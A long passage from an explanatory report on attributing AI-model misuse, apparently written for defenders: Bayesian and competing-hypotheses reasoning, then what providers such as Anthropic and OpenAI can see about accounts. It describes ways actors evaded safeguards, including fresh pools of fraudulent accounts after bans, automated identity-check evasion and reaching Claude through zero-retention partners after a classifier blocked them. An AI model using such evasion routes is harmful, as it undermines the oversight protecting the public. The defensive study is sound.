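A later experiment attached numbers to both the words and the codes. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, recruited 227 Canadian graduates online. They asked, for example, how probable it was that a suspect belonged to a gang if a background check found this "likely". They also asked how probable it was that an informant's claim was accurate, given its grades. The average answers were:

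- "Likely": 68%
- "Highly likely": 77%
- A1: 83%
- C3: 59%
- F3: 44%

The answer for "likely" fits the American table. The table doesn't include "highly likely", but an analyst who used it to mean "very likely" would have at least 80% in mind, which is more than the average reader understood. Readers in the study gave their own interpretations, so it doesn't show how they would interpret the words with the official percentages printed beside them.

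Karvetski and Mandel also cite unpublished answers from 82 intelligence experts, who put the chance that a claim was true at 93% for A1, 61% for C3 and 53% for F3. The two groups nearly agreed on C3, but the graduates saw a 17% chance that an A1 claim was wrong, compared with 7% for the experts. Someone outside the profession could therefore give an intelligence agency's best evidence much less weight than the agency intended.

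### Combining evidence with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is the standard way to calculate how much new evidence should change a probability. It's easiest to use with odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, meaning one chance for and nine against.

**New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio**

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false.

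Suppose an analyst starts with a 10% probability that Group A carried out an intrusion. The malware contains an encryption routine that appears in 90% of Group A's intrusions and in 10% of comparable intrusions by others. The likelihood ratio is 90/10, or 9.

1. The analyst starts with odds of 1 to 9, or 10%.
2. The encryption routine multiplies the odds by 9. They are now 9 to 9, or 50%.
3. The analyst finds a second overlap, an unusual routine for packing stolen files, which is also nine times as common in Group A's intrusions. The odds rise to 9 to 1, or 90%.

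The third step is correct only if the two overlaps are independent once we know who carried out the intrusion. This means that among Group A's intrusions, those with the encryption routine must be no more likely than the rest to have the packing routine. The same must be true among intrusions by everyone else.

Now suppose both routines come from one toolkit that leaked online, and everyone who uses it leaves both traces. Once the analyst has seen the encryption routine, they can be sure of finding the packing routine, whoever the intruder was. The second overlap has a likelihood ratio of 1, so the probability stays at 50%.

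The leak could weaken the first overlap as well. If the figure of 10% for other intruders dates from before the leak, it is probably too low now. If 30% of other intruders' attacks contain the encryption routine today, the likelihood ratio drops from 9 to 3, and the analyst should be only 25% sure that Group A is responsible.

Pieces of evidence are often partly dependent on each other. For example, the packing routine might be an optional part of the toolkit that Group A switches on in 90% of cases and other users in 60%. Its likelihood ratio would then be 1.5, which would raise the probability that Group A is responsible from 50% to 60%.

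Analysts therefore need to ask why two pieces of evidence appear together before counting both. Twenty matching functions may all come from one shared library. Three companies may name the same group because two of them read the third's blog post. Under the Admiralty System too, analysts rate information 1 only if the sources that confirm it are independent.

The starting probability also makes a large difference. If it were 1% instead of 10%, the same two independent overlaps would make Group A only 45% likely. Analysts rarely have good figures for the starting probability or for how often other intruders use a piece of code, so the result is usually only a rough guide. Writing the numbers down still helps, because colleagues can see which one they disagree with.

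People who combine evidence by intuition tend to give probabilities too close to an even chance. Karvetski and Mandel gave participants six invented cases in which a graffiti suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. Each case had a background check and claims from two graded informants. They then applied Bayes' rule to each participant's own interpretation of the words and codes used in the evidence. The resulting probabilities were on average 33 percentage points from an even chance, while the participants' own answers, once adjusted to add up to 100%, were only 13 points away.

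Participants were told to treat the evidence as independent, so their caution was a mistake. Some of it would be sensible in a real investigation, where analysts often can't rule out a hidden common source.

### Analysis of competing hypotheses

ODNI also expects analysts to assess plausible alternatives to their main judgement. The best-known method for this is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), devised by the CIA analyst Richards Heuer. Applied to an intrusion, it works roughly like this:

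1. List hypotheses that exclude each other and together cover the possibilities. Perhaps Group A did it, another group used Group A's leaked toolkit for convenience, or another group deliberately imitated Group A.
2. Make a table with the hypotheses as columns and the evidence as rows.
3. Go along each row and rate how consistent the evidence is with each hypothesis, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).
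4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to choose between them. The leaked toolkit fits all three hypotheses, so it goes.
5. Add up only the negative ratings. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it ranks first.
6. Check whether the ranking depends on a few items, and note what future evidence could change it.

The method is meant to stop analysts from only collecting support for their favourite suspect. Working along the rows makes them ask whether they would expect the same evidence if someone else were responsible, which they also need to know to calculate a likelihood ratio.

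The scoring rule is harder to defend. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, give an example with five pieces of evidence. Four strongly support the first hypothesis and one strongly contradicts it. One mildly supports the second hypothesis and one mildly contradicts it. Only contradictions count, so the second hypothesis wins with a score of −1 against −2. Mandel and colleagues suspect that the rule comes from misusing the idea that science advances by refuting theories. A single piece of evidence rarely refutes a claim about who broke into a network the way one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white.

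ACH also has no step for prior probabilities. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) point out in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* that its results can depart from Bayes' rule when some hypotheses start out much more likely than others. Such unequal priors are normal in attribution, where a few groups may account for most attacks on a given kind of victim.

Mandel and colleagues tested analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 50 British intelligence analysts. They randomly assigned half to be trained in ACH and use it, while the others worked however they liked. Everyone estimated the probability that a detainee belonged to each of four fictional tribes, using the size of each tribe and 12 facts about the detainee. The ACH group's probabilities were off by 26 percentage points on average and the other group's by 21, a difference that could easily be chance. Random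 answers would have been off by 33.

Both groups also gave the four tribes probabilities that added up to far more than 100%, averaging 177% for the ACH group and 154% for the others. ACH made analysts much better at rating how useful each fact was, but this didn't make their final answers more accurate.

The experiment didn't cleanly compare structured with unstructured thinking. Dhami and colleagues examined how the same 50 analysts had worked and found that 80% of the group without ACH had drawn up a similar table anyway. The ACH group was also less likely to use the sizes of the tribes, as one might expect, since ACH has no step for doing so.

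Other tests of ACH haven't been much more encouraging. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2008) found that people's existing beliefs affected how they assessed new evidence, and that ACH reduced this bias only among participants who weren't analysts. The study had just 24 participants across four conditions, so it is weak evidence either way. In Karvetski and Mandel's graffiti experiment, participants assigned to use ACH did no better than the others on any measure. Their answers to mirror-image cases differed by 22 points on average, compared with 18 for the others.

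Karvetski and Mandel also describe an earlier experiment in which ACH users tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as independent, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. An analyst studying the leaked toolkit could easily make the same mistake by giving each matching routine its own row.

These experiments used invented puzzles that supplied the hypotheses. In real investigations, a table may help analysts think of a suspect they would have missed, or help a reviewer find a weak step. The experiments don't rule out these benefits, but they give little reason to trust the scores.

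Simple corrections made after the analysts had finished worked better. Mandel and colleagues adjusted each analyst's four probabilities to add up to 100%, which reduced the average error by 35%. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts brought the total reduction to 61%. Averaging reduced the error of random answers by a similar amount, so much of that gain came from cancelling noise. But it also made the analysts' ranking of the four tribes more accurate, which didn't happen with random answers.

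### Checking grades against what came out later

The most serious objection to confidence levels is that hardly anyone checks them. An analyst who attributes an intrusion may never learn whether the attribution was right, whereas a weather forecaster who predicts a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained and, after many such forecasts, can see whether it rained about 70% of the time.

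*Developing expert political judgment* (2016) describes a four-year series of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Because the organisers scored every forecast, they could show that less than an hour of training improved accuracy by 6 to 11%.

Ordinary intelligence reports are harder to score, even when the outcome is known. *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market* (Mandel, 2019) discusses a study that tried to score them. Five analysts who had not worked on the reports first gave their own forecasts on the same questions, then had to infer the reports' probabilities from the text. Their own views may have influenced their reading.

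Defenders of attribution can reply that the truth about who was responsible does sometimes emerge. Prosecutors may indict the people behind an operation, a hacking contractor's internal files may leak and reveal its staff, clients and tools, or a defector may describe an agency's work. For example, the US indictment of members of APT1's military unit supported Mandiant's conclusion about who employed the intruders.

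Checking attributions against indictments has limits. An indictment is only an accusation, and it may not be independent of the company's report, since prosecutors may have read it. Governments are also more likely to bring charges where the evidence was strong from the start, so a good record in those cases doesn't show how often a moderate-confidence attribution is right.

There are also few cases to learn from. Suppose a company has given 20 attributions a probability of 80% and later learns which were right. If its estimates are sound, about 16 should be. With only 12 right, the company would have good reason to suspect overconfidence, because sound estimates would give 12 or fewer only about 3% of the time. With 14 right, it couldn't tell much, since that could easily be bad luck. A company that publishes only "moderate confidence" has no number to compare with its results.

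Companies could test part of their grading without learning who was responsible. If high confidence means an estimate is well founded, new evidence should change high-confidence estimates less often, and by less, than low-confidence ones. A company that keeps dated records of its judgements could check whether this is true.

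## What a provider can see about an account, compared with intrusion evidence

Mandiant and Unit 42 base their attributions on servers, malware and logs from breached companies. An AI provider has little of that evidence, but it does have a customer's sign-up details, the IP addresses they connect from and, unless a contract rules it out, all of their prompts and the model's responses.

A trace is less useful for attribution when many other people leave it too. For an analyst studying malware, those other people are intruders, but for a provider they are mostly ordinary customers. Russian text inside a password stealer is a lead, while a prompt in Russian means little by itself, because many Russian speakers ask chatbots about recipes and homework.

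### Eight kinds of evidence

Providers don't state in their case reports how often innocent customers leave each kind of trace, so the third column is a rough judgement.

| Evidence | What it can show | Among innocent users | How easily it changes | Nearest intrusion counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and payment | A name, phone number, card or email that recurs elsewhere | Disposable emails and virtual cards are fairly common | Easily, at a small cost per account | Domain registration records |
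| Network address and device | Rough location, or a connection shared with other accounts | VPNs are very common | Address in seconds, device with more effort | Addresses of control servers and of logins to them |
| Timing | Working hours, reactions to outside events | The same hours fit everyone in a time zone | Easily, with scheduled jobs | Login times, dates inside malware |
| Language | First language, professional jargon | Every major language is common, official jargon less so | Easily in outputs, less easily in prompts | Language settings, text left in code |
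| Stated identity and purpose | Employer, role, client, aim | Very common | Instantly, since lying is free | A nickname in malware |
| Uploaded files and code | Access to private material | Uploads are common, but particular private files are rare | With difficulty, if the work depends on them | Tools and stolen data left on a server |
| Reusable instructions | How an operation works, sometimes for whom | Common, but long identical private text is rare | Easy to edit, costly to abandon | Custom malware and its settings |
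| Outputs found in public | Where the work went | Common, since many people publish what a model writes | Light rewriting defeats an exact match | A known tool on a victim's machine |

Of the things a provider can see about an account, registration details are the easiest to replace. Operators whom Anthropic tied to the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, with disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and proxies on home internet connections. When Anthropic banned these accounts, the operators moved to a second pool. Unlike an incident responder, a provider can ask the suspect for proof of identity. Anthropic sometimes does this when an account shows signs of resale or seems to be in an unsupported country. Some criminals can get past such checks. One Russian-speaking group had already automated the process of passing identity verification on exchanges and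 marketplaces.

A network address is weaker evidence when more people share it. In a Chinese surveillance case, Anthropic saw the same commercial VPN exit in two of three linked operations. Many unrelated people may use one exit, so the match is about as weak as two domains sharing a hosting server.

Timestamps are more trustworthy than they are in malware, because the provider records each request using its own clock and the user can't backdate it. Weapons engineers in northern Yemen test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Timing like this can link an account to an event that other people also recorded. Working hours are becoming less useful as evidence, though. One Chinese espionage group ran thirteen collection agents on a schedule, so the timestamps show when the job ran, which may not be when the operators were working.

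Private files are stronger evidence of who is using an account. An Iranian surveillance unit had Claude build a web interface for what was probably a government case-management system, using the system's source code, which few outsiders would have.

Reusable instructions are the closest equivalent to private malware. They include system prompts, memory files (notes that an agent keeps between sessions) and skills (packaged procedures that an agent loads for particular tasks). They take work to write, so actors tend to keep them. For example, one user gave Claude the same mission against the Muslim Brotherhood in hundreds of sessions by using a doctrine file. The file also named senior officials of the United Arab Emirates as the intended recipients of the work. But people can copy instructions as easily as malware, so a shared file alone doesn't show that two accounts have the same owner.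 One influence operator was building a course to teach others the workflow.

In the Diamond Model, an account's registration, payment, timing, language and stated identity mostly describe the adversary. Network addresses and devices are infrastructure. So is the account itself, which, like a hijacked server, may belong to someone else. Uploaded code and reusable instructions are capabilities. The AI model is also a capability, but every customer has access to it, so that access doesn't distinguish one customer from another. Information about victims can come from target lists in uploaded files and from outputs that surface in public.

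An incident responder usually starts with a victim and no information about the adversary. A provider starts with some information about the adversary, even if it is only a false name, but often knows little about the victim. A list of targets shows whom the actor intended to attack, which may be very different from whom the actor reached.

### What users say about themselves

Users sometimes reveal a lot about themselves. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so the users of three Iranian accounts, which Anthropic labelled GTG-34001, connected through VPNs and registered with foreign phone numbers. They then repeatedly told the model where they were, which institution they worked for and what their role was. Their documents had the institution's branding in the footer.

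Anthropic connected the accounts to three propaganda bodies: the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, the Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi province, and the Bina Cultural Observatory. The users had planned campaigns, written doctrine manuals and designed fake personas. One set of documents described a nine-part international influence portfolio and the organisation of the Supreme Leader's funeral.

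Any user can give a false employer, and users often lie to make a request look harmless. In the GTG-17001 case, a user working on an anti-torpedo system claimed to be a manufacturer in the US defence sector. Anthropic assessed that the user was associated with a Chinese defence manufacturer, though it couldn't identify which one.

The Iranian users' claims are more believable because the users could lose the account by admitting they were in Iran, and someone with no connection to a propaganda office would gain little by claiming one. A student or a fantasist might still make such claims, but would probably not use a ministry's planning documents over many sessions.

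The branded footers add little to the user's claim to work for the institution, because we would expect someone pretending to work there to use a matching footer too. Influence operators do use models to forge official papers. For example, a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic used one to forge documents from the country's gendarmerie and defence ministry.

Public sources are more independent. Anthropic used them to confirm the roles of the people who led a "cognitive warfare" command room in Mashhad. It also combined them with account telemetry to link the Bina account to a director-level official, and saw content from the operation on channels sympathetic to Iran's Revolutionary Guard.

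A public biography can confirm that an official exists and holds a certain post, but not that the official was the person typing. An assistant or a contractor could draft documents in the official's name. Anthropic's conclusion covers this possibility because it places each user "within or on behalf of" an institution.

### Outputs that turn up in public

In GTG-24015, four accounts served as a news desk for Russian state media. Anthropic compared what Claude had written for them with what the outlets published. One text appeared word for word on Sputnik Africa's X account. Another appeared on a Telegram channel associated with Sputnik and drew about 2,000 views. The news agency RIA Novosti ran slightly different versions of that text's headline. At least one piece was broadcast on Russian airwaves. Anthropic was highly confident that the users passed Claude's outputs to Russian state-owned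 and state-funded media.

Two people are very unlikely to produce the same paragraph by chance. But a model's output can also match a published article because the user pasted the article in and asked the model to tidy it up, which users often do. The provider has to check that the output came before publication and that the user hadn't supplied the text. It can usually check both in its own records, if it still has them.

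The length of the matching text also matters, because two editors could easily write the same six-word headline about an election. A match with one site may only mean that the site copied another. Several pro-Kremlin publications reprinted the RIA Novosti article, so finding the text on one of them would not be evidence that the publication was connected to the account.

A good match shows that text went from an account to an outlet, perhaps through intermediaries, but not that the user works there. The people in this case included a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a contractor who wrote in Spanish and an employee of a state-owned outlet. Anthropic needed other evidence to tell these roles apart, and it couldn't determine how much of the outlets' total output came from Claude.

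### Traces of language

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute (IBI), a self-described "expert community" that claimed to be in Israel. The operators wrote their prompts in Russian, mostly asked for comments in English, and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian.

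The instruction to conceal that the user is Russian is better evidence than the fact that they wrote in Russian. Many innocent people write in Russian and want natural English back. Far fewer ask a model to hide that they are Russian, although someone tired of hostile replies might. Readers of the finished comments on Substack saw only the English.

Outsiders could see a different clue in an article on IBI's website, which referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". Germans call this alliance of socialists, liberals and greens the traffic-light coalition, after the parties' colours, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and some other Slavic languages. An English or German writer would be unlikely to use that word, so OpenAI concluded that the article was probably machine-translated from a text in a Slavic language.

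This slip is weaker evidence about the accounts. OpenAI's models hadn't written the article, and the people who prepared the website may not have been the people using ChatGPT. Of the 36 articles on the site that OpenAI checked, 34 were stolen from elsewhere on the internet, and an odd phrase in a copied article reveals the first language of its original author or translator. The Russian prompts narrow "a Slavic speaker" down to a Russian speaker.

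OpenAI judged that the accounts very likely originated in Russia but did not attribute them more specifically, and the language does not show who paid for the work. A few real people in Israel may have represented IBI at conferences and in article submissions, but OpenAI couldn't determine their relationship to the institute or to the operators.

Models have probably made a user's prompts more revealing than the finished text. In one of Anthropic's surveillance cases, a Chinese-speaking user who knew no Arabic tried to recruit informants in Syria. Claude drafted the messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they came in. The recipients saw only fluent Arabic, while Anthropic could see that the sender worked in Chinese.

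### The provider sees the other half

Anthropic loses sight of an influence operation once the campaign goes live, and then relies on public research and data from other platforms. Social media companies have the opposite problem, since they see the posts but not the plan behind them. Similarly, an incident responder can recover the malware that ran and work out which files left the network, but rarely sees the targets that the intruders considered and dropped.

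What a provider sees can complement intrusion evidence. In 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories described a surveillance product from a leaked company brochure. The product's stages included infiltrating private chat groups, phishing their members and breaking into their devices. Anthropic later banned an account, apparently run by or for the same company, that was using Claude to sort social media users by location and politics. The account also had more than 255 synthetic personas. This activity fitted the early stages in the brochure, but Anthropic couldn't confirm that anyone had carried out the later ones.

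The provider's information about results may also come from the actor. A Turkish company's tool for manipulating Malaysian politics displayed millions of views and likes for one official's account. Anthropic could read these figures but not verify them, and a firm that sells influence has a reason to inflate them.

What a provider can see is closer to intrusion evidence when an actor lets an agent carry out the attack. If Claude runs commands inside a victim's network, the provider can see the machines and the stolen data. This helped Anthropic identify more than 20 organisations that the Russian espionage actor GTG-20006 had targeted. Microsoft separately reported on how the actor stole data and delivered malware through hotel WiFi.

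Most of the misuse that Anthropic has studied happens before an attacker starts moving through a victim's network. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. About two-thirds had used Claude to develop malware, but only 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement, or getting from one machine to another inside a network. For a typical account in this group, the provider would therefore see malware being developed but might never learn where it was used.

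### When the provider keeps nothing

Under zero data retention, a service arrangement for approved customers, the provider doesn't keep prompts and outputs. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains that the safety systems already in use with this arrangement check each interaction individually. These systems may catch a request for ransomware, but nothing is stored, so an investigator can't search last month's conversations for a mention of the user's employer or compare the model's outputs with a post on Telegram. The investigator may still have sign-up, payment and login records.

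Anthropic's version leaves slightly more data. Anthropic keeps the results of its automated safety checks, and if a Claude Code session breaks its rules, it may keep the prompts and outputs for up to two years. These records are useful for showing misuse but less useful for attribution, because people may be more likely to reveal who they are in a routine session about a staff rota or a funding application, which safety classifiers aren't designed to flag.

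Companies must apply for zero retention, so a threat actor is more likely to benefit from someone else's agreement than to have its own. In May 2026, Anthropic investigated a platform that gave life-science researchers in unsupported regions access to Claude and used a zero-retention service to hide their prompts. Anthropic found the platform only after a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible. After the bans, the researchers continued to reach Claude through partners with zero retention.

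Anthropic's *Covered Models* now sets a default minimum retention period of 30 days for the company's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Eligible customers can keep zero retention on older models, and some companies have a temporary exemption for the newer ones too. Thirty days is short for attribution work. Unit 42 normally watches a cluster for at least six months before promoting it, and an investigator who discovers an account in its fifth month might have only the last few weeks of text. Anthropic can keep text for longer once a safety investigation covers it.

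Both companies are building systems that look for patterns across many sessions without letting their staff read the content. Through Private Safety Processing, OpenAI receives only the type and severity of suspected misuse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a version in which the data can stay in the customer's cloud storage and the customer's staff review any warnings. These systems should catch misuse that unfolds over weeks. But a label like "cyber misuse, high severity" doesn't identify anyone, so the provider has to ask the customer who was involved and what they did. A bank whose key was stolen by a criminal will probably want to help, but a reseller that knows what its users are doing probably won't.

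A provider can see even less when customers use its model through a partner platform. Many companies use Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), so their accounts are with AWS. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that in June 2026, Bedrock customers could use Fable 5 only if they agreed to send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic. AWS's *Data retention* now describes that setting as legacy and states that AWS itself keeps the text for up to 30 days without passing it on. AWS does not keep the text for older models such as Opus 4.8.

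AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that, under current rules, AWS staff may review Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic that a classifier has flagged and may ask the customer to explain it. An attribution would therefore depend on AWS's investigators or on their cooperation with Anthropic. Buying through AWS doesn't always create this dependence, because a separate product, Claude Platform on AWS, follows the same retention policy as Anthropic's own API, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

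### Skill and technique

Analysts used to treat skill as a clue to identity because few groups had much of it. Suppose 60% of state-run intrusions once used custom tools against dozens of victims, compared with 5% of other intrusions. Seeing that pattern would have multiplied the odds that a state actor was responsible by 12. If AI models raise those figures to 80% and 40%, the same pattern only doubles the odds.

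These numbers are invented, but the hand-picked cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report suggest a change in this direction. One French-speaking hacktivist broke into at least 14 organisations, partly by using a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, and built a search engine for the stolen data. Two undergraduates were among the operators in a Chinese espionage operation that found new vulnerabilities in a major security product.

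A provider can sometimes separate a user's skill from the model's. An incident responder sees only the finished exploit, but the provider can see whether the user explained the flaw to Claude or just asked it to break in. In one extortion case, the operators often left Claude to make sense of systems they may not have understood themselves. A user's prompts are therefore a better measure of their ability than the attack is, though they still don't identify the user.

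The most detailed data on skill and technique come from the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied. They chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, summarised each account's activity, extracted the techniques from the summary, and matched these to MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques. The median account used 16 techniques.

They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds together the actor's threat profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. Technical sophistication is part of this score and would correlate with it automatically, so they removed it before comparing the two. The correlation between sophistication and the rest of the score was 0.28, which means that differences in sophistication account for about 8% (0.28 squared) of the variation in the remaining score. The number of techniques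 had a similarly weak correlation of 0.27.

The group behind the largely automated espionage campaign of 2025 had the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than some low-risk accounts. It stood out for the software it had built around Claude, which let the model carry out much of the attack without supervision. Lateral movement was the best single marker of risk. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all the accounts studied.

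The weak correlations may understate how closely skill and harm are related among customers in general, because the study included only banned accounts. A user might be banned either for looking skilled or for doing something harmful, and leaving out everyone who did neither can weaken the correlation. The score is also Anthropic's own measure of how concerning a case is, not a record of damage done.

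More importantly for attribution, the study measured risk, not identity. A correlation of 0.28 between skill and risk doesn't show whether skilled users are more likely to work for a state, or whether two accounts run by the same actor use more similar techniques than two accounts run by different actors. Testing the second question would require accounts whose operators are already known, so that pairs with the same operator could be compared with pairs with different operators.

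The study's figures suggest that broad technique labels would be poor evidence that two accounts belong to the same actor. FireEye's rarity formula gives malware development a weight of ln(832/560), or 0.40, because 560 of the 832 accounts did it. Lateral movement gets ln(832/54), or 2.73, but only 54 accounts did it. Two users who both "develop malware" may also have written very different things, such as a crude keylogger and a spying tool for phones, so the particular code and instructions should be much better evidence.

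### Whether a model erases its user's style

Programmers' habits in naming things and laying out code can identify them. *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (2025) reported up to 65% accuracy in attributing C++ programs to their human authors, and 68.7% for Java, with just one earlier sample from each author.

Models also have recognizable coding styles, which is one reason malware from two unrelated people can look alike. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) used a dataset of 32,000 C programs written by eight models and reported up to 95.4% accuracy in identifying which model wrote a program. A provider gains almost nothing from this method, because it already knows which model its customers used.

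It's less clear how much of the user's style survives. Pordanesh and Tan (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rewrite programs to fool a classifier that identified who wrote them. The results depended heavily on the prompts, and the programs were hard to keep working. Both models are very old now, and current ones can probably rewrite code more reliably.

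Evidence that AI makes ordinary software more uniform is mixed. *Does AI-Assisted Development Homogenize Software?* (2026) found that Java code was less similar after language models arrived than before. *Converging Naming Styles, Persistent Network Locality* (2026) studied naming styles in six programming languages on the code-sharing site GitHub. Newer projects were more alike overall, but in five of the languages, developers who were closer in the collaboration network still had more similar naming styles. Some of a group's habits can therefore survive widespread use of AI. Neither result shows that an analyst could pick out one person, and the variety in Java might come from different projects and instructions rather than different authors.

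Malware that a person and a model wrote together is a harder problem. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) lists both joint authorship and the attribution of malware to threat actors as tasks for future research. A model can probably hide much of its user's coding style, but nobody has yet shown that it reliably hides all of it.

A provider can also study the prompts, which users more often write themselves. *PromptPrint* (2026) found that people have distinctive prompting styles on average, but that each person's style changes with the task. The same person writes short commands when asking for code and longer sentences when asking about facts. Matching prompts to users by style alone ranked the right user first only 24.9% of the time.

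The study's measure of separation, d′, explains how both findings can be true. It is the distance between the average scores of correct and wrong matches, in standard deviations, and here it was 0.95. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a correct match beats one randomly chosen wrong match about 75% of the time. With hundreds of wrong candidates, though, at least one will usually score higher than the correct match by chance.

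*Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) tested a situation closer to an investigation. The researchers removed identifying details such as IP addresses and tried to match conversations to known users by their content. Among about 30 people using coding agents, they correctly identified 50–75% in at least one conversation. Among 500 to 1,500 chat users, the figure was at most 10%. They set the method to wrongly match no more than 10% of people who weren't among the known users.

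An error rate of 10% is far too high for searching a whole platform. If a provider compared 100,000 innocent accounts with its list of banned users, up to 10,000 could match somebody on it. The method would be more useful for ranking a few accounts that an investigator already suspects for other reasons, such as a shared payment card or shared private files.

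## Deciding that several accounts belong to one operation

An investigator who catches one account misusing a model usually wants to find the others in the same operation. Wrongly linking one account can distort every later comparison, as it can with intrusions. Accounts are harder to group than intrusions in one respect, because people can lend, sell or copy nearly everything connected with them, including the login.

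### Three relations that look alike

Imagine three accounts that connect through the same VPN exit and use the same long instruction file for writing political comments. Any of these relations would produce that pattern:

- **One person with many accounts.** The user opens a new account whenever the provider bans the last one or it reaches its usage limit.
- **One team with separate accounts.** Colleagues have their own logins and share the file because they do the same job.
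- **Strangers who share a tool or service.** A seller gives every customer the same file and the same connection, and the customers have never heard of each other.

Accounts run by one person or by a team belong to one operation, while accounts run by strangers do not. Who runs the accounts also determines what an investigator can conclude about one account from another. Suppose the user of one account mentions living in Mashhad and working for a ministry. If one person runs all the accounts, both facts apply to all of them. If a team runs them, the other users probably work for the same ministry but may not live in Mashhad. If the users are strangers, neither fact carries over to the other accounts.

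Timing can help distinguish one person with several accounts from a team. Someone who types by hand tends to use accounts in turn, while colleagues are often active at once, though a person running scheduled agents can also keep ten accounts busy simultaneously. Work that moves between accounts is better evidence. If one account stops halfway through an unpublished report and another continues it an hour later, the accounts probably belong to the same person or to close colleagues. A manager's corrections in the second account would point to a team. Strangers who bought the same package are more likely to have unrelated aims and no private material in common.

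These relations can also combine, since each member of a team may have several accounts. Even a single account can carry requests from unrelated people. Anthropic found one that a reseller used to pass on requests from more than a dozen customers.

### Scoring a pair of accounts

Statistical agencies face a similar task when they match two lists of people that have no ID number in common. In 1969 the statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter published what became the standard theory of how to do this, called record linkage. It compares records in pairs and uses two probabilities for each field, such as surname or year of birth:

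- *m* is the probability that the field matches if both records belong to the same person.
- *u* is the probability that it matches if they belong to different people.

A match multiplies the odds by m/u, the likelihood ratio from Bayes' rule, and a mismatch multiplies them by (1 − m)/(1 − u), which is normally below 1. Fellegi and Sunter added the logarithms of these ratios, which is equivalent to multiplying the ratios, and set two cut-offs. The agency links pairs that score above the upper cut-off, rejects those below the lower one, and has a clerk review the rest. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for any error rates the agency accepts, this rule leaves the fewest pairs for the clerk.

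In an invented example, an investigator has identified one of an actor's accounts and compares it with 100,000 others, ten of which belong to the same actor. The prior odds that any given one of these belongs to the actor are therefore about 1 to 10,000.

| Evidence | Matches if same owner (m) | Matches if different owners (u) | Ratio for a match | Ratio for a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same VPN exit | 40% | 2% | 20 | 0.61 |
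| Identical rare prompt file | 50% | 0.01% | 5,000 | 0.50 |

A candidate that matches on both the exit and the file has odds of 20 × 5,000 to 10,000, or 10 to 1, a probability of about 91%. Counting the accounts gives the same answer. Four of the actor's ten other accounts share the exit, and two of those four also have the file. About 2,000 unrelated accounts share the exit, and 0.01% of those, or 0.2 accounts, should also have the file. The search should therefore find two of the actor's accounts for every 0.2 unrelated ones.

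Now suppose that one seller supplies both the VPN connection and the file. The file is no longer rare among strangers who share the exit. If 10% of them have it, its ratio falls from 5,000 to 5, and the odds become 1 to 100, or about 1%. The search still finds the actor's two accounts, but it also returns about 200 of the seller's other customers. To get back to 90%, the investigator would need further independent evidence with a combined ratio of about 900. An unpublished document that appears in both accounts might be enough, as long as the seller didn't supply that too.

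The example assumes that accounts either have the same owner or are unrelated, which leaves out teams. Ten colleagues who all use their office's template would match on it about as often as ten accounts run by one person. The template might have a likelihood ratio in the thousands for "one operation" against "strangers", but close to 1 for "one person" against "one team". To tell a person from a team, an investigator has to compare those two hypotheses separately, using evidence that differs between them.

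Realistic figures are also hard to get. A provider can estimate how often accounts with different owners match (*u*) by comparing random pairs of accounts, since nearly all of them have different owners. Estimating how often accounts with the same owner match (*m*) requires accounts whose owners are already known, and these probably come disproportionately from careless actors. Very rare evidence also makes *u* hard to estimate. If a file never matches in a million random pairs, *u* is small, but the sample can't show whether it is one in two million or one in a billion.

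### Matching accounts by their text

Software that compares writing could supply some of these ratios. Researchers usually have it either rank the possible authors of a text or decide whether two texts have the same author. *AuthBench* (2026), a benchmark with about 428,000 documents by 154,000 authors, supports both tasks. As with the malware classifiers, ranking scores can mislead when the real author isn't among the candidates.

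*PromptPrint*, which used 20,680 prompts from 1,034 users, shows how large the difference is. When the writer was certain to be one of the known users, the best method picked the right one 64.2% of the time. When the writer could be a stranger, the two best methods had equal error rates of 38% and 42%, compared with 50% for coin flips. An equal error rate of 38% means that a method can be set to reject 38% of known users and accept 38% of strangers. At that setting, a match raises the odds that the writer is a known user by a factor of 62/38, or about 1.6.

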